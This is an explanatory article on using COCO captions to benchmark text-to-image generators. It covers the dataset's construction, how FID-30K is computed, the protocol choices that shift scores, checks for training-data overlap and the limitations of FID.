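# COCO captions as a test for text-to-image models, and what the dataset leaves out

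## What COCO contains and how it became a test for image generators

COCO (Common Objects in Context, also written MS-COCO) is a dataset of everyday photographs with object labels and English captions. Computer-vision researchers at Cornell, Microsoft Research, Facebook and several other institutions released it in 2014 so that others could train and test programs that find objects in pictures. The captions were meant for teaching programs to describe pictures. Researchers later used the dataset for the reverse task, testing text-to-image models, which produce images from written descriptions. COCO supplies many thousands of descriptions together with the real photographs they describe. The tester gives the model a caption as its prompt and compares the generated images with the photographs.

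By 2022 this was the standard published test of image generators, and research papers from late 2026 still report it. Its results depend on which photographs COCO's creators collected and what they told the caption writers. They made those decisions with other uses in mind.

### Choosing the objects and the photographs

The pictures a search engine returns for a word like "bike" tend to show a single object, large and unobstructed, in the middle of the frame. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, called such pictures iconic and suspected that recognition programs worked well on them but badly on other pictures. They wanted pictures of ordinary, cluttered scenes, with objects that were half hidden, far in the background, or recognisable only from their surroundings.

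The COCO team began by listing countable objects, such as chairs and cars, and left out sky, street and grass. They used everyday names, such as "dog" rather than "mammal" or "German shepherd". Candidates came from earlier datasets, including PASCAL VOC with its 20 categories, and from a list of frequent English words for visible objects. The team also asked several children aged 4 to 8 to name every object they saw indoors and outdoors. The co-authors then scored each of the resulting 272 candidates from 1 to 5, based on how common the object is, how useful it would be in applications and how much it differs from the other candidates.

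The researchers adjusted the voting results to produce a final list of 91 categories. They balanced the larger groups (animals, vehicles, furniture and so on), removed objects for which they could not easily collect 5,000 examples, and kept all the PASCAL categories for compatibility. The 2014 release labels only 80 of the 91. It omits hats, shoes and eyeglasses because they were too numerous, blenders and hair brushes because they were too rare, and six others, such as windows and street signs, because they were too hard to label consistently. The 80 include frisbee, snowboard, hot dog, parking meter and baseball glove, but not goat, guitar, wheelchair or candle, which had been candidates.

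The team collected the photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose pictures come disproportionately from North America and Europe. A search for "dog" there tends to return iconic pictures, such as portraits of dogs. A search for "dog + car" returns messier pictures, and the team was somewhat surprised to find that these usually contained several other kinds of object that nobody had searched for. They therefore searched for pairs, either two objects or an object and one of 40 scenes, such as a kitchen, a beach or a parking lot. They took at most five pictures by one photographer from any short stretch of time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then looked through the results in grids of 128 and removed the remaining iconic pictures.

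COCO contains 328,000 images. Each image has, on average, 3.5 of the dataset's object categories and 7.7 individual objects. Images in PASCAL VOC and the much larger ImageNet average fewer than two categories and at most about three objects. Only one in ten COCO images shows a single category. Of the 886,000 objects that workers outlined in the 2014 training and validation images, nearly 270,000 are people.

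The 2014 release has 82,783 training images, 40,504 validation images and 40,775 test images. Lin and colleagues published the labels for the first two groups and withheld those for the third so that nobody could tune a program to the test answers. The test captions were also withheld. Anyone who wants public captions that a model has not trained on therefore uses the validation set, and "a COCO score" for an image generator nearly always means a score on validation captions.

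### Writing the captions

For *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues hired Mechanical Turk workers to write five captions for each image. The 2014 release has 413,915 training captions and 202,520 validation captions. Workers had to write at least 8 words per caption, describe all the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details. They were not to begin with "There is", speculate about the past or future, report what somebody in the picture might say, or give people proper names.

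COCO captions are short and leave out much of the detail in the photographs. Two examples are "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building" and "A horse carrying a large load of hay and two people sitting on it." They don't mention the city, the make of the bus, the weather or the style of the photograph. Most workers wrote little more than the minimum length. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average COCO caption is 10.5 words long. It compares one caption, "A bowl of broccoli and apples with a utensil", with a description of the same photograph from Localized Narratives, another project whose annotators wrote about four times as much. The longer description adds a white table, a blue and white tablecloth, a water glass, plates and a blurred background.

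Two people given the same picture and the same rules write different sentences. Chen and colleagues collected one extra caption for each test image and scored it against the other five with BLEU, a measure of shared wording on which 1 is a perfect match. The extra captions scored 0.663 on single words and 0.217 on phrases of up to four words. Nearly everyone mentions an elephant, for example, but only a few people mention the brightness of a scene. A COCO caption therefore records what one worker thought important, and many different pictures would fit it.

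### Why captioned photographs can test an image generator

COCO's captions were meant for research on image captioning, which the survey *From Show to Tell* (Stefanini, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) defines as describing the visual content of an image in natural language. A text-to-image model does the reverse, producing an image from text. An early design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), trains two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

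Later systems build up an image in many small steps. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) presented OpenAI's DALL-E, which represents a picture as a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each holding one of 8,192 learned visual codes. The model predicts the codes from the caption one after another, much as a language model predicts the next word, and a second network turns the finished grid into pixels. Diffusion models instead start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time, using the caption to guide each step. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) presented Google's Imagen, which uses one diffusion model to make an image 64 pixels square and two more to enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024.

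Many different images could fit the caption about the bus, and COCO's photograph shows only one possible combination of bus and building. Comparing a generated image with that photograph pixel by pixel would therefore penalize good results. The caption and photograph instead help a tester judge whether the generated image shows what the caption describes and whether it looks like a photograph. The first judgment requires only the caption. For the second, the tester compares a collection of thousands of generated images with a collection of thousands of photographs. Since the captions describe the photographs, the two collections should contain a similar mix of buses, beaches and dinner tables, and the remaining difference should come mostly from the model.

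Human judges can also compare generated images with COCO's real photographs. Saharia and colleagues showed raters images with their captions and asked whether the caption was accurate. COCO's photographs scored 91.9 out of 100 and Imagen's images 91.4, so Imagen had almost no room left to improve on this question. When raters were asked which of two images looked more real, they chose Imagen's over the photograph 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell. The figure rose to 43.9% when prompts that mention people were removed, a difference that matters because so many COCO images show people.

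Human raters are slow and expensive, but a program that replaces them needs a way to compare images by what they show. A neural network can do this by turning each image into a list of numbers, called its features. A network that has learned to recognise objects produces similar features for pictures with similar contents, so two photographs of buses can have similar features even if few of their pixels match. The usual score for realism, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), measures how far the features of the generated images as a group are from those of the real ones. A lower score is better.

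CLIP, a family of networks from OpenAI, extends the idea to language by placing images and sentences in one feature space. It was trained on a web-scale collection of images and their accompanying text. Training moves an image's features towards those of its own text and away from those of other texts. *ZeroCap* (2021) describes the basic use, in which CLIP takes an image and a list of sentences of the form "This is an image of X" and picks out the best match. The distance between an image's features and a sentence's can also be used to score how well a generated image fits its prompt. Ramesh and colleagues generated 512 images for a caption with DALL-E and kept the ones that CLIP scored highest.

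### From training set to zero-shot test

Ramesh and colleagues trace modern work on text-to-image generation to *Generating Images from Captions with Attention* (2015). Its model, alignDRAW, tended to produce slightly blurry images, so the researchers sharpened them with a second network. In 2016 Scott Reed and colleagues got better images with a GAN. For some years afterwards, researchers mostly trained and tested their generators on the same small datasets, chiefly COCO and CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. With COCO, they trained a model on the training captions and photographs, then used it to generate images for the validation captions.

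Ramesh and colleagues changed the procedure with DALL-E, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 250 million image–text pairs from the internet. They tested it on 30,000 COCO validation captions without training it on COCO's captions, which researchers call a zero-shot test. They found that the training data still contained about 21% of the validation photographs, though none of the captions, because it included part of a large Flickr collection from which COCO's images came. They recomputed the scores without those photographs and saw no significant change. In a human comparison with DF-GAN, a leading model that had trained on COCO, a majority of raters found DALL-E's image more realistic for 90% of captions.

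Later papers kept the 30,000 captions, and FID-30K (FID computed from 30,000 images generated from COCO validation captions) became the score that developers of each new system tried to lower. The table draws on comparisons by Saharia and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. Yu's group built Parti, a large Google model of the same general type as DALL-E.

| System | Year | FID after training on COCO | Zero-shot FID |
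|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 2018 | 35.49 | |
| DM-GAN | 2019 | 32.64 | |
| DF-GAN | 2020 | 21.42 | |
| XMC-GAN | 2021 | 9.33 | |
| DALL-E | 2021 | | 17.89 or about 28 |
| GLIDE | 2021 | | 12.24 |
| Make-A-Scene | 2022 | 7.55 | 11.84 |
| DALL-E 2 | 2022 | | 10.39 |
| Imagen | 2022 | | 7.27 |
| Parti | 2022 | 3.22 | 7.23 |

The trend is clear, but the individual figures are less reliable. Saharia and colleagues list DALL-E at 17.89, while Yu and colleagues list it at about 28. Ramesh and colleagues plotted DALL-E's result and described it as within 2 points of what they considered the best earlier system, DF-GAN. Neither number is within 2 points of DF-GAN's 21.42 in the table, so the three papers presumably measured the scores somewhat differently.

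Parti's FID lead of 0.04 over Imagen also means little. Yu and colleagues generated 16 images per caption and used another network to select the best, while Saharia and colleagues used Imagen's output without selection. *Ambient Dataloops* (2026) reports that retraining one text-to-image model from different random starting weights changed its COCO FID from 10.11 to 10.14. That difference is nearly as large as Parti's lead, though it comes from a single comparison.

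Large differences in FID were more informative. When Yu and colleagues enlarged Parti from 350 million parameters to 20 billion, its zero-shot FID fell steadily from 14.10 to 7.23. Training on COCO lowered it to 3.22, close to the 2.47 scored by 30,000 real photographs from COCO's training set.

The two teams with the best scores also looked for other tests. Saharia and colleagues called COCO the standard benchmark but complained that its "limited spectrum of prompts" gave little insight into differences between models. For example, versions of Imagen with two different text-reading networks performed similarly on COCO, but human raters clearly preferred one of them on DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts that the team wrote. Yu and colleagues published about 1,600 prompts, called PartiPrompts, for much the same reason.

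### Who still reports COCO scores in 2026

Researchers who compare methods still often use COCO. *FisherDistill* (2026), a paper on distillation (training a fast model to imitate a slow one), computes FID from 30,000 validation captions against all 40,504 validation photographs. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) uses 10,000 captions and adds newer tests such as GenEval and DPG-Bench, in which other programs check whether the objects and details in a prompt appear in the image. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) even reports models trained on COCO, as was usual in 2018, though it describes its results from a much larger training set as more useful. The absolute score hardly matters in work like this, because researchers want to know whether their change made a model better or worse, and COCO is a familiar and easy way to compare the two versions.

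COCO captions can be an insensitive test even for that purpose. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) gives current models text encodings stripped of sentence context and measures how far a CLIP-based score falls. Under one such encoding, FLUX.1's score dropped by 3.0 points on DrawBench prompts and by 0.5 on COCO captions. The drops were 3.7 and 1.9 for FLUX.2, and 2.7 and 0.8 for Stable Diffusion 3. The drops are plausibly smaller on COCO because models draw scenes like a bus beside a tall building much the same with or without sentence context.

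The COCO score is no longer always a main result. In *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion*, Hsu, Wang and Schwing (2026) report GenEval, DPG-Bench and a third prompt set in the main text and put COCO in an appendix. Their two models score 19.34 and 18.74, far worse than Imagen in 2022, though the models are small. They argue that the test favours models trained on data that resembles COCO. Most of their training captions average 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 17 for COCO captions, and one of their image sources is mainly stylised art. They did not test this explanation by retraining on COCO-like data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

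*CoRe* (2026) has more direct evidence. Fine-tuning its models on synthetic images raised their COCO FID to between 28 and 33, roughly DM-GAN's level in 2019. *CoRe* also reports an FID of 27.35 for the released version of another model, MiniT2I, whose developers had published the FID of an earlier checkpoint, from before fine-tuning. But in Hsu and colleagues' experiments, a short round of fine-tuning raised the smaller model's GenEval score from 0.47 to 0.85. Fine-tuning may well worsen a model's COCO score while improving its results on other tests.

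This probably helps to explain why reports on new general-purpose models now lead with other tests. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) relies on Qwen-Image-Bench, which covers aesthetics and creative work as well as accuracy, and on arenas, websites where users vote between two anonymous images. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) also uses Qwen-Image-Bench, along with a test of long written text inside images. *GenOlympiad* (2026), which covers leading commercial systems such as OpenAI's GPT-Image 2.5, Google's Nano Banana 2 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro, checks its scores against arena ratings. These are only a few papers, but *i1* (2026) lists five benchmarks that recent technical reports commonly use, and COCO is not among them. GenEval is on the list, but *i1* warns that it may not match human judgement and reports it only for completeness.

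## Setting up a test: captions, reference images and settings

The name FID-30K specifies little of the test, so the tester still has to pick the captions, prepare the photographs and choose the model's settings. Some of these choices hardly affect the score, but others move it by several points, which is more than the gap between many of the systems researchers compare.

### Choosing the captions

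COCO has a smaller validation set in addition to the one from 2014. In 2017, its maintainers redivided the captioned photographs into about 118,000 for training and 5,000 for validation, according to the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025). Image search researchers often divide the 2014 release in the same proportions. The *Survey of Visual-Semantic Embedding Methods for Zero-Shot Image Retrieval* (2021) gives the usual split as 118,287 and 5,000.

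The 2014 set is better for testing image generators because it is larger. *RELAY* (2026), a paper on matching images with text, counts 25,014 captions for the 5,000 photographs of the 2017 set. That is too few for 30,000 different prompts, and using them all would produce about five generated images for every reference photograph. Because the total exceeds 25,000, some photographs must have more than five captions, which can break code that expects exactly five. The 2017 set is still useful for quick checks during model development.

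Training a model on the 2017 training set and then testing it on the 2014 validation set is a serious mistake, because the training set contains at least 35,504 of the 40,504 validation photographs, along with their captions. The model's FID-30K would then mostly measure its performance on training data.

The usual number of captions, 30,000, goes back to the DALL-E test, and the main argument against it is the time it takes to generate the images. *CoRe*'s model takes 4.75 seconds per image on an Nvidia H100 chip at its slower setting, or almost 40 hours for 30,000 images, though generating them in batches is faster. Using 10,000 captions cuts the work to a third and 5,000 to a sixth, but FID rises when there are fewer images, even if they are just as good. With identical settings, *CoRe*'s model had an FID of 20.18 on 5,000 development captions and 10.10 on the 30,000 test captions. The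 captions differed too, but sample size probably explains most of the gap. A score from 10,000 captions therefore isn't comparable with an FID-30K.

The tester must also decide which of a photograph's captions to use. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) prints five captions for one photograph of a table. One reads "a fork is laying on a small white plate", and another describes a table full of dirty dishes. A model could reasonably draw a close-up from the fork caption and a messy dining room from the other. Most testers take either the first caption listed for each photograph or a random one. Across 30,000 photographs, the two methods should give a similar mixture of captions, as long as nobody picks captions by looking at the results, but taking the first caption is easier for others to reproduce.

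The tester draws 30,000 of the 40,504 photographs at random, and the model starts each image from random noise. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's random sequence, makes both steps repeatable on the same software. A laboratory with different software may get a different draw from the same seed, so publishing a list of image numbers is safer. *RELAY* avoids this problem by sorting its development images in an order that anyone can reconstruct. It sorts them by a hash, a code that a standard formula computes from a fixed text and the image number.

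The starting noise seems to have little effect on the FID. Hsu and colleagues repeated their ImageNet tests five times, each with different noise and 50,000 images. The standard deviation of the FID was at most 0.03, on scores between 2 and 3. COCO scores are higher and are computed from fewer images, so they could vary more.

### Preparing the reference photographs

The tester can compare the generated images with the 30,000 photographs whose captions served as prompts, or with all 40,504. With the matching photographs, both collections have the same mix of scenes, so a chance surplus of, say, kitchens among the prompts doesn't count against the model. The full set is the same for everyone, so a laboratory can compute the statistics once and reuse them, whereas the matching set changes with every random draw.

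The reference images need not be COCO photographs. *FisherDistill* notes that the paper on 1.x-Distill, a method for making fast generators, computed FID against images from the slower model being imitated. That score measures how well the fast generator imitates the slower model, but not how close its images are to photographs. *FisherDistill* used real photographs when it tested the same method.

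COCO photographs come in many shapes, while most tests generate square images. Testers usually shrink each photograph until its shorter side is the right length, then cut a square from the middle. A photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high loses a quarter of its area this way, sometimes including an object that the caption mentions. Stretching the photograph into a square would keep everything but distort it, so the generated images would differ from the references in proportions as well as content.

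The scoring program resizes the images a second time, because the network that computes the features for FID takes images 299 pixels square. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that widely used FID programs did this badly. When a program shrinks an image, each new pixel should average all the old pixels it replaces. These programs, written for the PyTorch and TensorFlow libraries, used a filter of fixed width however much they shrank the image.

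When an image is shrunk from 1,024 pixels per side to 299, each new pixel replaces about 12 old ones, but a fixed bilinear filter reads only four, so about two-thirds of the image is ignored. Fine textures and thin lines then turn into jagged edges or false patterns (aliasing), which alter the features. At 512 pixels the filter reaches nearly every pixel, though unevenly. The problem doesn't arise at 256 pixels because the program enlarges those images, but the tester can introduce the same fault earlier, when shrinking the COCO photographs to 256.

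Parmar and colleagues also found that file compression can distort the score. JPEG saves space by discarding detail, which leaves faint traces in the image. Generators trained on JPEG files don't fully reproduce these traces. If the tester also saves the generated images as JPEGs and adjusts the compression, FID can improve a great deal even though the model is no better. Parmar and colleagues published clean-fid, a program that widens the filter to suit the amount of shrinking and standardises the other steps. A tester who uses it should still save generated images in a lossless format, such as PNG.

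Image size also limits which scores are comparable. *Yuan-TecSwin* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a zero-shot FID-30K of 6.20 on images only 64 pixels square, where a face may cover a handful of pixels and most errors of detail disappear. That score can be compared with the 7.18 of another model by the same team, measured at the same size. It can't be ranked against scores at 256 pixels, such as the higher (worse) 7.27 of Google's Imagen.

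A size of 256 pixels suits comparisons with older work, since Imagen and many other systems were tested at that size. Current models usually generate images at 512 or 1,024 pixels, and 256 may be outside the range they were trained on. It is better to generate at the model's normal size and then shrink the generated images and the photographs with the same program. Much of the extra detail is lost either way, because the scoring network takes inputs of only 299 pixels.

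### Setting the generator

Guidance strength controls how hard a diffusion model pushes an image towards its prompt. During training, developers hide the caption from a small share of the examples, 10% in the case of Hsu and colleagues, so that the model learns to remove noise both with and without a caption. At each step of generation the model makes both predictions, and the program combines them:

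$$\text{guided} = \text{without caption} + w \times (\text{with caption} - \text{without caption})$$

Here $w$ is the guidance strength. At $w = 1$ the result is the prediction with the caption, and at $w = 3$ the difference the caption makes is three times as large.

Stronger guidance usually makes images fit their prompts better, up to a point, but also makes them look less natural. Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off and got their best FID on ImageNet with a guidance strength of only 1.14. A tester can therefore get a better FID by turning guidance down, without changing the model.

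*CoRe* shows how large the effect can be. With a constant strength of 3 and 128 steps, its model had a COCO FID of 13.87. With 64 steps and a strength that rose from 1 towards 5, the same model scored 10.10. The second recipe lowered its GenEval score for following prompts from 0.461 to 0.430. The paper openly reports the better recipe for each test, but neither recipe gives both 10.10 and 0.461.

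*CoRe* chose the settings for its FID test fairly. It compared them on 5,000 COCO captions kept apart from the test captions, then ran the best settings once on the 30,000 test captions. If a tester instead tries a dozen settings on the test captions and reports the lowest FID, part of the improvement is luck. The comparison is also unfair if only one of the models is tuned this way.

The sampler, the procedure that turns noise into an image, can affect scores even when guidance stays the same. Hsu and colleagues compared two versions of their model on ImageNet. With a sampler that adjusted its step sizes automatically, the versions scored 2.15 and 2.08. With 256 fixed steps, they scored 2.09 and 2.12, so the order reversed. Differences this small are not a sound basis for judging which design is better.

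The last choice is whether to generate one image per caption or several and keep the best, usually the one that CLIP scores highest. Selection can be a realistic test, since many users generate several images and choose one. But it measures the generator and the selecting network together, and picking from 16 images takes 16 times as much computing. *CoRe* leaves two such FID scores out of its comparison. One is OFA-L's 10.5, which came from the best of 24 images, by a model that had also trained on COCO. The other is DREAM-L's 10.4. DREAM-L scored 10.0 without selection, so choosing images for their match to the caption doesn't necessarily lower FID. The paper is not quite consistent, because it keeps MAGVLT-B's 12.08, which came from choosing among 32 images, and marks it with a note.

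One image per caption is the better default. If the tester also reports a best-of-several score, readers need the number of images and the selection method.

### Three protocols from November 2026

Three papers from the same month show how much FID-30K tests can differ. The table gives the settings for their main COCO results. For *FisherDistill*, it covers the tests based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available model from 2022.

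| | Hsu and colleagues | *FisherDistill* | *CoRe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption for each image | random | not stated | first |
| Reference photographs | the 30,000 matching ones | all 40,504 | the 30,000 matching ones |
| Image size in pixels | 256 | 512 | 256 |
| FID program | torch-fidelity | clean-fid | pytorch-fid |
| Generation steps | 50 | 1 | 64 |
| Guidance strength | not stated for COCO | none | rises from 1 towards 5 |
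| FID | 19.34 and 18.74 | 8.46 | 10.10 |

Scores within one of these columns are comparable. Hsu and colleagues can say that their larger model did slightly better than their smaller one. *FisherDistill* can compare its 8.46 with the 8.58 of DMD2, a rival method that it retrained and tested in the same way, and with the 8.60 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself. The 0.12 gap between FisherDistill and DMD2 is small, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated COCO runs. *CoRe* can compare its 10.10 with the 12.44 of a version whose text and image representations were frozen before it learned to generate.

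The scores of *FisherDistill* and *CoRe* can't be ranked against each other. Image size, reference photographs and resizing all differ, and any of them could account for a gap of 1.6 points.

The results from Hsu and colleagues and from *CoRe* are easier to compare because they use the same image size and the same kind of reference set. The gap of more than 8 points is larger than the 3.8 points that *CoRe* gained by changing its recipe, so *CoRe*'s images are probably closer to COCO photographs. The size of the advantage is uncertain because Hsu and colleagues don't state the guidance strength for this test. They used 6.0 for their other text-to-image tests, and if they kept it for COCO, a weaker setting might have improved their FID.

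Even scores in the same table may not be comparable. *FisherDistill* lists a worse FID for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (23.39) than for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 (8.60), although the newer model scores far higher on GenEval (0.708 against 0.442). The paper follows a different earlier protocol for each group of models, so the FID for Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes from 30,000 captions at 512 pixels and the one for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 10,000 captions at 1,024. It compares methods only within a group, and readers should do the same.

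Retesting a model is more reliable than copying its published score. *CoRe* did this for two versions of MiniT2I, both taken before their final fine-tuning:

| Version | Published FID | FID under *CoRe*'s protocol |
|---|---|---|
| MiniT2I-B/16 | 10.51 | 15.54 |
| MiniT2I-B/32 | 13.69 | 13.42 |

A protocol can evidently change the order of two models as well as their scores. B/16 is clearly better by the published scores but clearly worse by the new ones. *CoRe* shrank the images from 512 to 256 pixels and used its own references, while the published figure for B/16 relied on COCO statistics computed at 512. The paper doesn't test which difference caused the change. *CoRe* reports a GenEval score of 0.878 for the fine-tuned B/16, almost the same as the published 0.873, so a general fault in its handling of MiniT2I seems unlikely.

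### Checking whether the model has seen the photographs

A model in a zero-shot test may still have been trained on the validation photographs. They were on Flickr before COCO existed, and developers of image generators collect training data from the web.

Other datasets also contain COCO images. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, reports that VQAv2 and RefCOCO take their images from COCO, and that GQA draws on Visual Genome, which includes COCO images. LLaVA-1.5, a model that can describe pictures, trained on all three. Many image generators now learn from captions written by such models. *CoRe*'s training captions came from LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the same family, and the team did not check them against its test sets. Some knowledge of COCO could reach a generator this way, though any effect on FID is probably small.

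With access to the training data, a tester can look for copies in stages. The method that takes the least computation compares hashes of the image files, since identical files have identical hashes. *RELAY* does this and also checks whether images come from the same Flickr photograph. Hashes miss copies that have been resized or saved again, so the next stage needs a network whose features stay similar after such changes. *FineVision* (2025), a large public training set, comes with a program that uses such a network to find the most similar image in 66 test sets for each training image. The program flags every pair above a chosen similarity.

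People then have to inspect the flagged pairs, because many are only lookalikes. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) compared three public web collections with 25,417 test images from datasets other than COCO. The search flagged 1,195 pairs, but inspection confirmed only 15 of the test images (0.06%) as copies. One of the collections was CC12M, which *CoRe* also uses for training. The result suggests that CC12M contains few copies of test images in general, but it doesn't show how many COCO photographs are in the collection.

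Ramesh and colleagues used a similar procedure for DALL-E. They trained a network to recognise copies and used it to find the closest training image for each validation photograph. They then sorted the photographs by closeness, inspected the results and chose a threshold by hand so that few real copies would escape. The 21% of photographs they removed therefore probably included some that were not copies. Removing the 21% did not change the scores significantly.

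Other checks have found very different amounts of overlap. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) collects several:

- Under 1% between a large set of Instagram images and each of four validation sets, one of them COCO's.
- Between 1% and 5% between LAION-400M, a public web collection, and the test sets used with it.
- Up to 21.5% between CLIP's training data and its test sets.

The researchers used different methods and mostly different test sets, so we can't compare their figures to find the cleanest collection, but we also can't assume that a new collection would have a low figure. The paper points out that model developers have done most of these checks themselves and have often concluded that the overlap hardly mattered. It calls for independent checks, which are impossible when a company keeps its training data private.

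After finding copies, the tester recomputes the score without those photographs and their generated images. Removing a fifth of the images slightly raises FID just because the sample is smaller, so for a fair comparison the tester also computes a score with the same number of photographs removed at random. If the two scores agree, the copies made little difference. DALL-E's results suggest the scores will often agree, but this evidence comes from one 2021 model, and a model that saw the same photographs many times during training might behave differently.

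### What to publish with the score

Another laboratory can repeat a COCO test only if the paper gives:

- the COCO release, the number of captions, and a list of the image and caption numbers;
- the reference photographs, and how the tester cropped and resized them;
- the size at which the model generated images, any later resizing, and the file format;
- the FID program and its version;
- the exact version of the model, including any fine-tuning;
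- the sampler, number of steps, guidance strength and random seed, and how the tester chose them;
- the number of images per caption and any method of selection;
- whether the model trained on COCO, and the result of any search for copies.

It also helps to publish a score computed only from real photographs. *CoRe* splits its 30,000 reference photographs in half and reports an FID of 4.405 between the halves. Another laboratory can repeat that calculation in minutes. If its result is clearly different, the two laboratories are preparing or measuring the photographs differently, and their scores for generated images won't be comparable.

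## Measuring realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, a paper mainly about training generative adversarial networks. The usual measure at the time, the Inception Score, used only the generated images. It was high if a classifier recognised a clear object in each image and different objects across the set. FID also uses real images, so it can detect when a model's buses don't look like real ones.

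### From two sets of images to one number

The calculation starts with Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It uses the 2,048 features that the network computes for each image just before the final classification. Each feature is an average over the whole image, so it records how strongly a visual pattern is present but not where it appears.

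The program then summarises each set of images by its mean and covariance. The mean is a list of 2,048 averages. The covariance is a table with 2,048 rows and columns that records how much each feature varies between images, and which features tend to rise and fall together. Individual images play no further part. With $\mu$ for a mean and $\Sigma$ for a covariance, the score is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}} \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\,\Sigma_{\text{real}} + \text{Tr}\,\Sigma_{\text{gen}} - 2\,\text{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_{\text{real}}\,\Sigma_{\text{gen}}}$$

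The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The other three together compare the covariances. Tr stands for the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal.

The formula is easier to follow with a single feature. Suppose that its mean is 0 and its spread (standard deviation) is 1 in the real images, while in the generated images the mean is 0.5 and the spread is 0.8. The formula then reduces to

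$$\text{FID} = (0 - 0.5)^2 + (1 - 0.8)^2 = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29$$

Here the generated images have the wrong mean and vary too little. A model with exactly the right spread and a mean of about 0.54 would get the same score of 0.29, so you can't tell from the score alone which fault a model has.

Heusel and colleagues used only the mean and covariance for practical reasons. They assumed that the features follow a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, because it adds the fewest assumptions once the mean and covariance are fixed. If the features are normal, FID is the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

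Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities to increasing degrees. They added two kinds of noise, blurred the pictures, covered parts with black rectangles, twisted them into swirls, and replaced some with unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with every kind of damage, whereas the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. However, modern generators rarely produce such crude faults.

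### Why small samples raise FID

FID from a small sample is too high on average, even if every image comes from the same model. In the example above, suppose the tester knows the real mean but estimates the generated mean from ten images. The estimate will fall above or below 0.5 by chance, but these errors don't cancel because the formula squares the difference. The first term therefore averages 0.25 + 0.64/10 = 0.314 instead of 0.25. With 1,000 images the excess is only 0.00064. A real test has to estimate 2,048 means and about 2.1 million distinct covariance entries, so the errors add up to much more.

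Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the excess is roughly proportional to one over the number of generated images $N$:

$$\text{FID}_N \approx \text{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

$K$ depends on the model, so using the same number of images for every model doesn't make a comparison entirely fair. The researchers trained two GANs of identical design, and which one had the better FID depended on $N$.

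To correct for this bias, Chong and Forsyth compute FID for subsets of different sizes $N$, plot the results against $1/N$ and extend the straight line to zero, which corresponds to an unlimited number of images. They conclude that no comparison of ordinary FID scores is reliable. That seems too strong for large gaps, since the bias can reverse a ranking only if it differs between two models by more than their true scores do. For gaps of a few tenths of a point, the bias is a serious concern.

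The bias also explains why *CoRe* got an FID of 4.405 between two halves of its COCO photographs. The true distance is practically zero, so nearly all of the 4.405 comes from having only 15,000 photographs in each half.

### The effect of ImageNet classes

Inception-v3 learned only what helps to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes. None of those classes is "person" or "face", although many COCO images show people.

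*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) mapped which parts of generated portraits affect FID most. They were mostly outside the face, where the network detected ImageNet objects such as seat belts and bow ties. In pictures of cats, which ImageNet does cover, the parts that affected FID most matched the subject much better. A distorted face in a COCO test may therefore affect FID less than the furniture behind it. The paper also cites earlier work that found FID responds mainly to one object when a picture contains several, as most COCO pictures do.

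The researchers then tried to lower FID without improving the images. They generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, a leading GAN, and, without changing the generator, adjusted a weight for each image until a weighted selection had the lowest possible FID. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces and from 12.96 to 3.59 for scenes, a drop of about 70%. The selected images looked no better, and both the favoured and rejected images included good pictures and obvious failures. When the team measured the same selections with CLIP features, the distance fell by only 4% to 11%.

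Nobody selects images this way in an honest test, but training can have a similar effect. Projected FastGAN, which learns with the help of a network trained on ImageNet, can match StyleGAN2's FID on faces even though it distorts many more of them. When FID is computed with CLIP features instead, StyleGAN2 scores clearly better.

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains a single-step ImageNet generator to lower FID directly. The generator reached an FID of 0.72, far better than the 1.68 of real ImageNet validation photographs, although people can still easily tell generated pictures from real ones. Training against features from newer networks gave better-looking images but a worse FID.

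Yang and colleagues therefore propose measuring the distance in six feature spaces. In each space they divide the generator's distance by that of the real validation photographs, and they average the six ratios. Real photographs score 1 by definition, and the best generator scored 1.89. Their evidence is from ImageNet, but a low FID on COCO also means little if the developers trained the model to achieve it.

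*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models Against Multistep Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. One-step models with low FID produced faulty faces and fine details, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux produced coherent pictures but had higher FID. The one-step models were trained on ImageNet, which gives them an advantage when FID compares their images with ImageNet photographs.

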